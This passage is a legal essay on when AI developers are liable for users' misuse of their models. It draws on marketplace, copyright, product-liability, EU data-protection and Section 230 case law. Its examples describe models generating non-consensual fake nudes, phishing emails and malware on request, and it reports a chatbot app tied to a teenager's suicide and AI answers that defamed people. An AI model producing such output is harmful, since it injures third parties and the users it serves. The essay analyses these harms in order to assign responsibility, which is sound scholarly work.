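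Fashion designers had warned that if eBay had to act only on the particular fakes it knew about, brand owners would have to police the site constantly. The judges answered that eBay already had a commercial reason to remove fakes, because buyers who felt cheated might leave. That reason is weaker for AI developers. A person who buys a fake bracelet is eBay's customer, but a pensioner who receives a fraudulent email is usually not a customer of the developer whose model wrote it. The developer's customer is the fraudster, who may be satisfied with the service and have no reason to leave.

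### Wilful blindness

A company could try to exploit the rule by avoiding learning anything specific. Courts use the doctrine of wilful blindness to stop this. Judge Nelson (2023) confirmed in *Y.Y.G.M. SA v. Redbubble, Inc* that the doctrine requires a company to have both believed that infringement was probably occurring and deliberately avoided learning about it.

Redbubble runs a marketplace where people upload artwork and outside manufacturers print it on clothes and other goods. The fashion brand Brandy Melville found products with its trademarks on the site. Redbubble removed the listings that the brand reported, but Brandy Melville later sued, and a jury awarded it $520,000 (IP & Media Law Updates, *$520,000 Jury Verdict Against Redbubble for Willful Contributory Infringement*). The appeals court told the trial judge to reconsider the verdict, because wilful blindness requires knowledge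 of specific infringers or instances of infringement. A company has no duty to look for more infringement until it has that knowledge, and after that a genuine effort to stop the infringement may be enough to avoid liability, even if some continues.

Nelson drew on earlier cases that suggest how specific a complaint must be. In one, a copyright owner sent 150-page lists of its titles without saying which ones people had infringed, who had done it or when, and this did not give the recipient specific knowledge. In another, the language-software company Rosetta Stone told Google about more than 200 fraudulent advertisements, with their dates and domain names. Google apparently let the same advertisers continue, and the court allowed the claim to go to trial.

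The test is still hard to apply. In *Ninth Circuit Highlights the Messy Law of Contributory Trademark Infringement Online*, Goldman asks whether anything besides an ignored complaint could prove wilful blindness and, if not, whether the doctrine adds anything. He also points out that the court didn't specify what a valid complaint must contain. A brand owner might claim that a certain product always infringes and expect the marketplace to find every copy.

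The trial court's 2024 decision supports his criticism. When the case returned there, the judge upheld the finding of wilful blindness because Redbubble had spent relatively little on moderation and screened only a third of its products. That looks more like carelessness than a deliberate step to avoid knowledge. But on the same day as the Brandy Melville ruling, the Ninth Circuit (2023) had applied the same test to a claim by the games company Atari and found the evidence against Redbubble insufficient. Most of that evidence concerned infringement in general, and Redbubble had removed the particular listings that Atari reported.

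Some courts expect a company to investigate even when it knows only of a general problem. In a 2019 case that The Trademark Reporter discusses, the eyewear maker Luxottica had told a mall's landlords that unnamed subtenants might be selling counterfeits. The appeals court thought a jury could reasonably expect the landlords to take a quick look at 130 booths. Similar reasoning might one day apply to a developer that can scan millions of conversations cheaply. But scanning conversations means reading what people wrote in private, whereas a landlord can see fake sunglasses from the aisle.

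### Whether the rule survives *Cox*

Bernstein and colleagues think that *Inwood* is vulnerable now that *Cox* has rejected copyright liability based on knowledge and inaction. Like the Copyright Act, the Lanham Act, which is the federal trademark statute, does not expressly provide for secondary liability, and the worry about making intermediaries too cautious applies in both fields. *Sony* also described the trademark test as narrower than the copyright test, but after *Cox* it is the broader of the two.

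In *Sony*, the Supreme Court restated the *Inwood* test as covering a supplier who "knew" that a merchant was mislabelling goods, and left out the words about having reason to know. The Trademark Reporter suggests that courts might adopt this narrower version. Liability for wilful blindness would then be in doubt, because a company can avoid learning of a wrong without intending anyone to commit it.

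The rule has survived so far. *Cox* did not mention *Inwood*, and lower courts cannot treat a Supreme Court precedent as overruled just because a later decision is hard to reconcile with it. In *Pepaj v. Barcode Corp.* (July 2026), a federal judge in Washington dismissed a trademark claim against a commercial landlord and said there was no need to decide whether *Cox* applied, since the plaintiffs had not come close to meeting its standard. Neither precedent is binding for AI misuse outside intellectual property, so state courts hearing claims over fraud or fake sexual images can decide whether they find the reasoning behind *Inwood* or *Cox* more convincing.

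### Europe and the Take It Down Act

Under European law, a company that stores content for its users is generally protected from liability for that content unless it knows, or should realise, that the content is illegal. In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), the cosmetics company complained about counterfeits and other goods that it had not authorised for sale in Europe. The EU's Court of Justice explained two ways a marketplace can lose this protection.

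Under EU law, an online marketplace loses its exemption from liability for sellers' offers if it plays an active role, for example by promoting particular offers or helping sellers to present them better. It also loses the exemption if it knows facts from which a "diligent economic operator" would have recognised that an offer was unlawful, and fails to act promptly. The first condition could have mattered in the Tiffany case, because eBay had advised sellers to take advantage of demand for Tiffany goods and recommended "Tiffany & Co." as a keyword. That did not make eBay liable in New York, but a European court might have concluded that eBay was no longer a neutral host.

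The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) kept the knowledge rule and added detail. A complaint gives a host knowledge if it is precise and well supported enough for a diligent host to recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Most online platforms must also warn and then suspend users who frequently post obviously illegal content. They must give priority to complaints from "trusted flaggers", organisations that regulators have approved for their expertise. Governments may not require hosts to monitor everything. A host that searches for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith does not lose its protection just for doing so. The Act limits the liability a host would otherwise have under national law, but does not itself entitle victims to damages for what users post.

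The United States has a narrower statute, the Take It Down Act (2025), for intimate images published without the consent of the person shown. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from that person and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The duty has applied since May 2026 and covers AI-generated fakes. The Federal Trade Commission enforces it, and victims cannot use the Act to claim damages from a platform.

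The 48-hour duty applies mainly to services where users post content for others to see. So it covers a social network where someone posts a fake nude, but probably not an image generator that sends the image only to the person who requested it. The victim can get the picture removed from the network, but the generator can keep producing more.

### From listings to conversations

Among AI businesses, the marketplace rule best fits sites where people share altered models. Much like a marketplace listing, each uploaded model has its own page, a description and an account behind it, and anyone can see it and complain about it. If someone uploads a version of an image model that generates nudes of a particular actress, she can send the site a link, and the site can remove the model.

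With a chatbot, the closest thing to a listing is a request and its response. Only the user and the company see them, and the exchange may last a few seconds. The account is often more useful to examine, since a series of requests can reveal a purpose that one request does not. For example, a request for a polite email from a bank is innocent by itself but looks suspicious if the same person has also asked for a fake login page and a list of elderly customers.

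A notice could come from a victim, the police, a bank or a deployer. By trademark standards, a letter saying only that criminals use the model for scams would be too general to make the developer answerable. A letter might be enough if it included a scam message, its date and some reason to think the model wrote it, and if the developer could match the text to an account. The developer could also learn of a specific misuse without a complaint, such as when an employee reads a flagged conversation. If the user came through a deployer, the developer may be able to identify only the deployer. It could then pass the complaint on, and would have to consider cutting off the deployer if the deployer did not act.

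Removal also works differently. When eBay takes down a listing, it usually prevents a sale, but when a developer deletes a conversation, the user still has his copy of the fake image or the malware. The developer can, however, refuse further help by blocking the request or closing the account.

eBay gave most sellers three chances, partly because some of them honestly believed that their goods were genuine. Some misusers of AI deserve similar patience, such as a teenager who makes a mocking picture of a teacher without realising that it could be unlawful. A man who uploads a colleague's photograph and asks for a nude version is unlikely to have made an honest mistake, so there is a good case for closing his account the first time.

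### A complaint about a fake image

Suppose a nurse finds a fake nude of herself in a group chat at work. Data embedded in the file identifies the service that generated it. On Monday she sends the file to the developer and explains that she never agreed to it. On Tuesday an employee matches the file to an account, whose owner had uploaded her picture from the hospital's website and had also made images of two other nurses. The employee closes the account, blocks the payment card and keeps the records in case the police ask for them.

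Under the *Inwood* rule, this developer would owe the nurse nothing. It did not know about the user when he made the image, and it stopped serving him as soon as it found out. Suppose instead that the complaint sits unread for three weeks while he makes images of a fourth nurse. She would have a strong claim, because the developer had reason to know what he was doing and kept supplying him. The nurse who complained would have a claim only if he made new images of her in those weeks. The rule therefore compensates people who are wronged after a complaint but does little for the person who makes it.

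If the developer had deleted its records before the complaint arrived, it could not identify the user, and it would escape liability unless it had deleted them to avoid learning of misuse. The user might claim that the nurse had agreed. A developer cannot hold a trial, but it can suspend him while it checks. Complainants make mistakes, and Tiffany sometimes asked eBay to restore listings that it had wrongly reported. Suspending one hobbyist for a few days does limited damage, but cutting off a deployer with thousands of customers could do a great deal.

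### Stopping other users from doing the same

Closing one account does not stop the man's friend from uploading the same photograph. Whether the developer must prevent that depends on how far knowing of one misuse counts as knowing of similar ones.

American courts have been cautious. According to Nelson, the duty covers only the specific instances that the company knows or has reason to know about. But he also discussed a 2013 case in which the court demanded more, *1-800 Contacts v. Lens.com*. The contact lens seller Lens.com paid outside marketers to advertise for it, and one of them used the name of its rival 1-800 Contacts in an advertisement. The court held that Lens.com could be liable even if it did not know which marketer was responsible, because an email telling all of them to stop would have ended the practice without affecting anything lawful. The court added that a company need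 not end a practice merely because infringers might exploit it.

In the nurse's case, this reasoning supports blocking the same photograph for every user. It also gives some support to blocking any sexual image with her face, though the developer would need to store data about her face, which she might not want. A broader block on undressing anyone in an uploaded photograph would affect people who had consented, but probably few of them, and a court might find that acceptable. Blocking every email written in a bank's name would stop legitimate emails from banks and from companies that train staff to recognise fraud. A developer that went this far would be taking precautions against a type of misuse, which is what a negligence rule requires.

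European courts can go somewhat further. In *L'Oréal*, the Court of Justice said judges could order a marketplace to prevent further infringements of the same kind by the same seller. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook* (2019), it allowed an order to cover any user's future posts that were essentially the same as one a court had found defamatory.

### Feng's proposal for generative AI

Feng's *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs Drawing Experience on Internet Intermediary* is the most detailed attempt to adapt these rules to AI. It proposes how German law should develop to deal with outputs that infringe copyright or personality rights, which protect things such as a person's reputation and image. Feng argues that the Digital Services Act's protection for hosts does not apply directly to generated outputs, because users neither provide them nor ask the company to store them. German courts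 would need another basis for deciding when a provider is liable.

Feng bases this liability on duties of care, which German law imposes on people who control a source of danger. Someone who breaches such a duty is liable for a failure to act. For a generative AI provider, the duty would depend on knowledge of a specific infringement. That knowledge usually comes from a complaint by the person affected, but on services open to the public it could also come from a trusted flagger's report. The provider would also be treated as knowing about an output if its illegality was clear from the facts.

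Feng would count only what a human knows, because Feng doubts that a model can judge whether content is legal. An automated flag that nobody has read would not be enough by itself. Feng also takes from the Digital Services Act the idea that providers should not be presumed to know about infringing outputs just because they voluntarily search for them.

Once a provider knows of an infringing output, it must stop the model from showing it again. Feng wants filters to catch substantially similar outputs as well as identical ones, since users could otherwise get around the filters by changing a few words. To protect free expression, the filters should block only obvious cases, with human review where necessary.

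Some services would have to look for infringement without waiting for a complaint. Feng's example is a Chinese case about a platform where users could train and share small add-ons for an image model. One add-on made the model reliably produce Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and other users could then generate him. The court in Hangzhou held the platform to a higher standard of care because this feature increased the risk of infringement.

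The weakest part of the proposal is its treatment of developers that supply other businesses. Feng would exempt them from acting on complaints and from filtering outputs, whether they sell access to a hosted model or release its weights. Feng reasons that the deployer decides how to use the model and can better foresee the risks. That works for a reputable deployer. But if the deployer runs a nudify app and ignores its victims, the developer may be the only company that can stop it, by cutting off its access to the model. The exemption makes more sense for open weights, because the developer can't cut off access once it has released them.

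### Objections to waiting for a complaint

The most serious objection, as the example of the nurse shows, is that the harm happens before anyone complains. A buyer can get a refund for a fake bracelet, and eBay spent tens of millions of dollars a year on buyer protection, but a refund can't undo a humiliation or a death. Supporters can reply that much misuse is repeated. A fraud gang may use the same accounts for months, and an early complaint could protect hundreds of later victims. This is a good reply for fraud and harassment campaigns, but a weak one when a person uses a model to plan a single attack.

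Victims also have trouble complaining because they cannot search a chatbot's records to see what users asked for. Tiffany's employees could at least search eBay for "Tiffany" and "silver" and look through the results, although on some days there were more than a thousand. Banks, police and security researchers could report misuse on behalf of victims, much as trusted flaggers do in Europe. They are most likely to help with organised crime, where they already collect evidence from many victims, and are unlikely to notice a man harassing his former wife.

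Developers could fill some of this gap by looking for misuse themselves, but a knowledge rule gives them a reason not to look, because whatever they find can make them liable. Feng's protection for voluntary searches only reduces this problem, since a provider that finds a specific wrong and has a person confirm it would still have to act.

Another objection is that people whose accounts are closed open new ones. The evidence from eBay is mixed. The judge in the Southern District of New York found proof of only 23 cases in which a seller whom Tiffany had reported returned under the same user name. Tiffany also listed 178 people who had allegedly returned under different names, 17 of them at least five times. These numbers are small compared with the 284,149 reported listings, but Tiffany could count only the sellers it recognised.

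Someone who returns to a chatbot under a new name is harder to spot than a returning marketplace seller, because he does not have to advertise anything. The developer can compare payment cards, phone numbers and patterns of use, and under *Redbubble* an honest effort could be enough to avoid liability even if some people get through. The developer of an open-weight model has no account to close. A site that offers an altered version for download can remove it after a complaint, but copies already downloaded will keep working.

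## The view that control and profit make developers responsible

The nurse who complained about the fake picture had no claim against the developer under a knowledge rule. She might have one under a rule based on control and profit, even though the developer did not know about the man, because it could have refused his request and he was paying for the service.

Supporters of this rule think a business should bear the losses from an activity that it profits from and has the power to police. The company then gains nothing by ignoring misuse. Victims also don't have to prove what anyone at the company knew, which is hard to do from outside.

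American courts have developed this form of vicarious liability furthest in copyright. A company is liable if it has the right and ability to supervise the wrongdoer and a direct financial interest in the wrong, according to the commentary to the Ninth Circuit's *17.20 Secondary Liability*, a model jury instruction.

### From the flea market to Napster

The simplest example is a 1963 case in which an appeals court held a department store liable for bootleg records sold by its concession, because the store could supervise the concession's staff and took a percentage of every record sold. In *Fonovisa v. Cherry Auction* (1996), which Digital Law Online reproduces, the court traced the two-part test to that decision.

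Cherry Auction ran the flea market mentioned earlier, where stallholders sold pirated music. It could expel a stallholder for any reason and controlled which customers came in, so the Ninth Circuit thought it had enough power to supervise the stallholders. Its financial interest was less obvious, because it charged rent for the stalls and took no commission on sales. But it earned money from entrance fees, parking and food, and the court held that the cheap pirated recordings were a "draw" for customers. That was enough of a financial interest for the claim to go ahead.

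In *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), the same court applied the test to an online service. Napster was free to use and earned almost nothing, but the court found a financial interest because more pirated music attracted more users, and Napster's future revenue depended on having many of them. On control, Napster had reserved the right to close any account, and the court said that a company with such a right must use it to the fullest extent to escape liability. The court also accepted that Napster could police only the file names in its index, because it could not see the music itself.

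The Fourth Circuit's *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2024) shows how demanding the financial part of the test can be. The record companies had an email in which a Cox employee decided to give a repeat infringer another chance because "[H]e pays 317.63 a month." The trial judge thought such evidence proved a financial interest in piracy. The appeals court disagreed, because Cox profited from selling internet access, however subscribers used it, and would have collected the same fees if they had all stopped infringing.

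The record companies also argued that piracy attracted customers. About 13% of the traffic on Cox's network came from file sharing, and over 99% of that was infringing. But they hadn't shown that any subscriber chose Cox in order to pirate music. Subscribers with 20 or more infringement notices paid more on average than those with one or two, but this didn't prove the point, since a household may want a faster connection for films or games. The Fourth Circuit compared the case with an earlier one that AOL had won because there was no evidence that customers joined for the infringing material or left when AOL blocked it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the record companies' appeal on this point, so its 2026 decision in *Cox* dealt only with contributory liability.

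### Subscriptions and tokens

Many people pay a fixed monthly price for a chatbot. A subscriber who uses it to write fraudulent emails pays the same as one who uses it for recipes, and the developer would keep most of its income if every fraudster cancelled. Under the reasoning in *Cox*, the developer therefore has no direct financial interest in the fraud.

This changes if the misuse attracts users. Suppose an image service's subscriptions double within a week after it relaxes its rules on sexual pictures of real people, and most of the new subscribers leave when it tightens the rules again. The plaintiff who sued AOL lacked this kind of evidence. A free service could be in Napster's position if it tolerates such pictures to build a large user base.

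Businesses and programmers often pay by the token instead. A token is a short piece of text, about three-quarters of an English word on average, and the developer charges for each one the model reads or writes. If a gang generates 100,000 fraudulent emails of 300 tokens each, at $10 per million tokens, it pays the developer $300. The developer earns this money from the misuse itself, much as the department store took a share of each bootleg record sale. The source of the money is also less doubtful than it was with Cox's faster connections, because the developer's records may show what each request cost.

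The Fourth Circuit described the main question as whether the infringement causes the financial benefit, which depends on the source of the money, not the amount. So it matters little that $300 is trivial to a large developer, despite Akerman's doubts about misuse that is a tiny share of the total.

A test based on direct profit still gives odd results. If two developers generated the same fake image for the same man, only the one that charged by the token would have profited directly. The test could also hold the wrong company responsible. If a deployer charges its users a flat fee but pays the developer by the token, the developer has the direct financial interest, even though the deployer is closer to the users and knows more about them.

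Charging by the unit is not enough to make a supplier responsible for misuse. An electricity company charges a counterfeiter for the power he uses to print banknotes, but it is not responsible for them because it cannot supervise what he does with the power. The responsibility of a developer that charges by the token therefore depends almost entirely on whether it can supervise how customers use its model.

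A developer that hosts its own model will usually meet the control requirement. It handles both the request and the output, whereas Napster never held the music, although how well the developer can identify harmful requests and outputs is a separate question. A developer that supplies a deployer has a better argument that it lacks control. In 2007 a divided Ninth Circuit held that Visa did not control infringing websites merely because it could stop processing their payments. The developer could argue that it too can only put pressure on another business. But the websites could have continued without Visa, while a deployer cut off from the model cannot generate anything until it finds another model. The developer of an open-weight model may have a right under its licence to supervise use, but it has little practical ability to do so.

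A victim of fraud or harassment would also have trouble relying on this broad version of vicarious liability, because it is a rule of copyright law. Bartholomew and Tehranian, comparing it with trademark law, write that trademark courts require something like a principal-agent relationship. In *Hard Rock*, for example, the court refused to apply the copyright version to a flea market. Most injury claims also require employment, a joint enterprise or some similar relationship, and a user is not the developer's employee. To help the nurse, a court would have to extend the rule well beyond copyright.

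### When a marketplace counts as the seller

In another line of cases, courts have considered whether a marketplace has taken over so much of a sale that it should be liable as a seller. In the United States, most of these cases concern dangerous products sold on Amazon.

Heather Oberdorf bought a dog collar through Amazon from a seller called The Furry Gang. The collar broke on a walk, and the retractable lead sprang back and blinded her in one eye. Neither she nor Amazon could find the seller. In *Oberdorf v. Amazon* (2019), two of three appeals judges held that Amazon was a seller under Pennsylvania law and so could be strictly liable. They reasoned that Amazon was the only company she could realistically sue, that it could remove unsafe products, and that it could spread the cost of injuries through its fees. The full court set that decision aside to rehear the case, then asked Pennsylvania's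 highest court to rule on the question, but the parties settled before it did.

In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a laptop battery that exploded and badly burned Angela Bolger. She had bought it from a Hong Kong company that did not appear in court. Amazon had stored, packed and shipped the battery under its Fulfilled by Amazon programme, taken Bolger's payment and controlled communication with the seller. The court reasoned that Amazon had therefore played a central part in bringing the battery to her. The following year, another California court allowed a claim against Amazon over a hoverboard that the seller had shipped itself.

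Two state supreme courts reached the opposite conclusion. In *Stiner v. Amazon* (2020), an 18-year-old in Ohio died after taking caffeine powder that a friend had bought through the site. The court held that Amazon was not a supplier because the seller had shipped the powder and Amazon had never possessed it. In *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021), a toddler in Texas swallowed a battery from a remote control. Amazon had stored and delivered the remote, as it had Bolger's battery, but the court held that Amazon was not a seller because it had never owned the product.

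The courts disagree partly because Ohio and Texas have statutes that define who is a supplier or seller, while California's judges developed their own rule and could consider its purpose. The courts also have different ideas of control. Running the transaction was enough to make Amazon liable in California but not in Texas, where liability depended on owning the goods.

A federal regulator has taken a position closer to California's. In July 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which oversees recalls of dangerous goods, decided unanimously that Amazon was a "distributor" of more than 400,000 products sold through Fulfilled by Amazon. The products included faulty carbon monoxide detectors and children's sleepwear that broke flammability rules. Amazon had argued that it only provided logistics. According to Consumer Reports, the commissioners replied that Amazon "exerts extensive control"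 over these products, from pricing and payment to returns and refunds.

In January 2025, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) ordered Amazon to notify the public and offer refunds (CPSC, *Amazon Ordered to Implement Notification and Refund Remedies*). Amazon sued two months later in *Amazon.com, Inc. v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2025), and the two sides then began settlement talks. Product Safety Letter's *Amazon-CPSC Settlement Pushed Back to at Least April* (2026) reported in March that the judge had given them more time and that the CPSC's next brief was due on 1 April.

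These cases involved defective products, not misuse, and the people injured were mostly customers or members of their families. The cases are useful here because judges disagreed about how much an intermediary must do before it is itself responsible.

### How European courts draw the line

In *L'Oréal v. eBay*, the EU's Court of Justice said that a marketplace could lose its protection from liability by playing an active role. Three later rulings deal with how a marketplace can become directly responsible.

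In *Coty v. Amazon* (2020), a seller stored Davidoff perfume in Amazon's warehouse that the brand owner had not authorised for sale in Europe. The Court held that a company which stores goods without knowing that they infringe a trademark does not itself use the trademark, unless it also aims to offer the goods for sale. But the German court that referred the case had described Amazon's role as little more than storage. Coty argued that Amazon did far more, and the Court did not decide whether that would change the result.

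The facts were broader in *Louboutin v. Amazon* (2022), where other sellers had advertised red-soled shoes on Amazon. Christian Louboutin owns a trademark in red soles. The Court ruled that Amazon could itself be using the trademark if a reasonably observant visitor might think Amazon was selling the shoes on its own account. It said national courts should consider whether Amazon presents its own offers and those of other sellers in the same way, puts its logo on all of them, and stores and ships the other sellers' goods.

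Applied to AI, this reasoning would distinguish the company whose name is on the product from the company that trained the model. Someone who reads an answer in ChatGPT will naturally assume it comes from OpenAI. If a bank puts its own name on a chatbot built on the same model, customers may never learn who trained it. The bank then looks like the seller, and the developer looks more like the warehouse in *Coty*. But *Louboutin* is of limited help in cases of misuse, because it concerns what buyers believe, and the victim of a fake nude has not bought anything or been misled about who made it.

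*Russmedia* (December 2025) is much closer. Someone posted a false advertisement on a Romanian advertising site, using a woman's photographs and phone number to make it appear that she offered sexual services. Russmedia, which ran the site, removed the advertisement within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. Under the knowledge rule described earlier, the quick removal would probably have defeated her claim against Russmedia.

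The Court of Justice instead applied the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It held that Russmedia shared responsibility for the personal data in the advertisement, because it published advertisements for its own commercial purposes and its terms let it copy and distribute what users posted. Before publication, an operator in this position must therefore identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as information about a person's sex life, and check whether the advertiser is the person the data is about. If not, it must refuse the advertisement unless that person has explicitly consented or another exception applies. The protection for hosts does not excuse a breach of these duties.

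*Russmedia* is the strongest European support for holding a company responsible for a user's wrong before anyone complains. The woman in that case was in a situation very similar to the nurse's. A court could reason that an image service also processes a real person's data for its own purposes when it accepts their photograph and makes a sexual picture from it for payment. It is not yet established that *Russmedia* goes that far. The ruling concerned a site that published to the world, and an image generator may send its picture to only one user. The ruling would also do little for a victim of ordinary fraud, whose complaint is not about what a service did with sensitive data.

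### The developer as author

Some people think the comparison with marketplaces is too favorable to developers. A marketplace displays goods that somebody else made and described, whereas a model writes the email or draws the picture itself, and the developer chose its training data and design. On this view, the developer is more like the counterfeiter than like eBay, and should be directly liable, with no need for secondary liability.

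In November 2025 a regional court in Munich went some way towards accepting this view when it ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), concerned the lyrics of nine songs that OpenAI's models had memorised in training. GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, and it had produced recognisable versions.

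OpenAI argued that the user was responsible for the output. LG München I replied that the open questions put to the model did not determine the output's content, and that OpenAI had selected the training data and trained and designed the models. It also rejected the comparison with a sales platform, because a platform is not responsible for the content of its sellers' offers. The court therefore held OpenAI directly liable, including for damages, but added that control over the copying could pass to a user who provoked the output. OpenAI has appealed.

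A different chamber of the same court considered Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above some search results. A search for a Munich publisher together with the German word for a scam produced an overview that began by confirming the suspicion. It also contained claims that the publisher lured customers into subscriptions and often changed its name. The claims apparently resulted from a mix-up with other companies, and none of the linked pages made that connection.

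In a judgment of 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026) treated the overview as Google's own statement because Google had introduced the system and only Google could influence its algorithms. German law spares search engines from checking every page they link to, partly because the internet would be unusable without them, but the judges thought people could manage without the overviews. Google could also compare each summary with its source pages. The judges added that the publisher would otherwise have had nobody to sue, because the people who wrote those pages had never made the false claims.

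The court ordered Google to stop making most of the statements but awarded no damages. The publisher had complained beforehand, so the court did not have to decide whether Google's duty to check begins only with a complaint. Google said it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*).

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, connects the Munich ruling with decisions in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, and concludes that a company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for the system's output. That conclusion may be premature. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, compares the Munich judgment with one from Berlin a few days later, in a trademark dispute. The trademark owner argued that the search provider controlled the output and created new content (LG Berlin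 II, 2026), but the judges seem to have treated the AI answers much like ordinary search results.

In July 2026, the Delaware Superior Court let a similar claim proceed, on narrow grounds, in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. The activist Robby Starbuck says that Google's AI tools falsely told users that he had committed sexual assaults and had a criminal record. He had complained publicly since 2023 and sent Google's lawyers two letters in the summer of 2025. The judge did not have to decide whether an AI model's output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed that it can for the purposes of its motion to dismiss. In Delaware, a claim survives such a motion if success is merely possible.

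Starbuck's evidence may prove weak. He relies partly on statements generated by Google's own AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately biased it against him. Google says manipulative prompts produced the second statement. The judge left that dispute for later. OpenAI won a comparable case in Georgia in 2025, but only after both sides had gathered evidence. That evidence showed that the reader had seen warnings about errors and had not been misled.

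The GEMA, AI Overviews and Starbuck cases are about authorship, not misuse. No user was trying to wrong the songwriters, the publisher or Starbuck, and the questions about the songs came from GEMA's own lawyers. Each complaint was about what the model added to a fairly innocent question. In *Russmedia*, a user did set out to wrong someone, but the company ran a marketplace and hadn't generated any of the content. These cases leave open who is responsible when a user wants harmful output and the model generates it.

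### Section 230

Authorship also matters in the United States because Section 230, part of a 1996 statute, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a lie about a neighbour on a social network, the neighbour can sue the user but usually not the network, even if it knew about the post. The immunity does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property claims, so it played no part in the disputes over Tiffany jewellery and pirated music. It could matter a great deal in claims over defamation, fraud or violence.

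The statute protects a service only for information from another "information content provider", meaning anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. So a service can lose immunity for content it helped create. In a 2008 case, the Ninth Circuit held that a flatmate-finding site was partly responsible for discriminatory profiles because it made users answer questions about their sex and sexual orientation. The court held that the site was not responsible for what users wrote in an open comments box.

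Developers can argue that a chatbot also starts with an empty box, and the user decides what to put in it. They can add that a model draws on text other people wrote, much as a search engine shows extracts from websites. In *Beyond the Search Bar*, Gray and Block (2024) observe that people use chatbots as a kind of search engine, which blurs the line between finding content and creating it.

The argument against immunity is that a model composes its answers, often in sentences nobody has written before, whereas the flatmate site wrote nothing in its comments box. Justice Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that generated content would not be protected, and the two members of Congress who wrote Section 230 have said the same. Neither statement binds a court, and the Starbuck opinion never mentions the immunity.

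The text of the statute seems to favour the critics, at least when the model contributes the harmful part. If a user pastes in a defamatory letter and asks for the spelling to be corrected, the defamatory content comes only from him. But if he asks for a convincing fake message from a bank and the model writes one, the developer is partly responsible for creating it, and being responsible "in part" is enough to lose the immunity. Losing the immunity does not make the developer liable. It only allows the victim to try to prove a claim under some other rule.

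### The user's request and purpose

Developers have a good reply to the argument from authorship, which is that a user who misuses a model chooses what to ask for, whom to harm and what to do with the result. A message written to look as if it came from a bank can be used to train the bank's staff or to defraud a pensioner. The Munich court itself accepted that a user who provokes an output may take over control of it, and someone who spends an hour getting around a model's refusals has surely done so.

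The reply is most convincing when the wrong happens after the model has produced its output, because the developer did not send the fraudulent email, run the malware or attack anyone. It is less convincing when the output is itself the injury. The nurse was wronged as soon as the fake picture existed and the man could look at it, whether or not he shared it. He chose her, but the developer's computers made the picture from her photograph, and he could not have drawn it himself.

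A human ghostwriter, whose work resembles the model's, is not normally liable if a client later uses her letter to deceive someone. But if the client asked her to pose as his bank and request a password, we would expect her to refuse. We would blame her if she didn't, because she knew or should have known what he was doing. This suggests that the argument from authorship can justify holding developers liable for harm their users intend only when it is combined with knowledge or carelessness.

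A pure rule of control and profit requires neither. The man might have disguised his request so well that even the best available safeguards would have missed it. If he paid for each image, the developer could still have to compensate the nurse, just as if it had built no safeguards. *Napster* may offer some relief to a company that polices its service as fully as it can, but a court would then have to decide how much policing was possible and whether the developer had done it.

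## The view that developers owe reasonable care against foreseeable misuse

A negligence claim depends mainly on how much policing was possible and whether the developer did it. The nurse would have no claim if the man's disguised request had got past the best available safeguards. If the service had no safeguards against undressing people in photographs, she could claim for the first picture, before anyone had complained.

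Supporters of this rule reject the marketplace tests because those tests concern a particular wrongdoer. eBay could deal with counterfeits one listing at a time because each seller supplied the fakes. But an AI developer makes many of its safety decisions before it has any users, including what training data to use, which requests the model should refuse, and whether to filter outputs or check who its customers are. If the model will write malware for anyone who claims to be a student, closing one student's account leaves the weakness in place for everyone else. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) therefore argues that courts should examine how carefully people designed, tested, deployed and maintained a system.

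### What the victim has to prove

A victim must show that the developer owed her a duty of care and breached it. She must also show that the breach caused her injury, both in fact and closely enough for the law to hold the developer responsible, and that the law compensates that kind of injury.

The general duty to take care extends to strangers, so it does not matter that the nurse never dealt with the developer. Her harder problem is that people usually have no duty to stop others from doing harm. Choi notes exceptions for defendants who had custody of the wrongdoer or actively increased the danger. A developer may call itself a bystander who failed to intervene. That is hard to accept when its model made the fake picture, but easier when the model only repeated facts from an encyclopedia.

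A federal court in Florida considered a chatbot company's duty of care in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Sewell Setzer, who was 14, became dependent on an app whose chatbots played fictional characters, and killed himself after months of conversations with them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google, which had supplied it with computing power and later licensed its model. Judge Conway found no authority for the argument that the company's control over the app created a duty like a hospital's to its patients. But in Florida, anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others owes them a duty if they can control that risk. Conway let the negligence claim go ahead because Garcia alleged that the defendants knew of the dangers when they released the app.

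*Garcia* involved harm to the app's user, not misuse of the app against a third party. Florida's rule covers risks to other people in general, so it could extend to victims of misuse, but courts elsewhere may be less willing to recognize such a duty. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun manufacturers did not owe people shot with illegally obtained handguns a duty of care in how they marketed and distributed their guns. The court worried about limitless liability and thought the link between the manufacturers and the shootings too remote. OpenAI makes a related argument about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

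If there is a duty, the next issue is whether the developer met it. Choi explains that the standard is the same for an unpaid hobbyist as for a paid expert. Both must know the techniques that a reasonably prudent model builder would know, but neither has to adopt research that is not yet well established in practice. The care required also depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, and on the burden a precaution would impose, including on lawful users. A developer must therefore do more to keep its model from helping someone attack a hospital's network than to keep it from writing rude poems.

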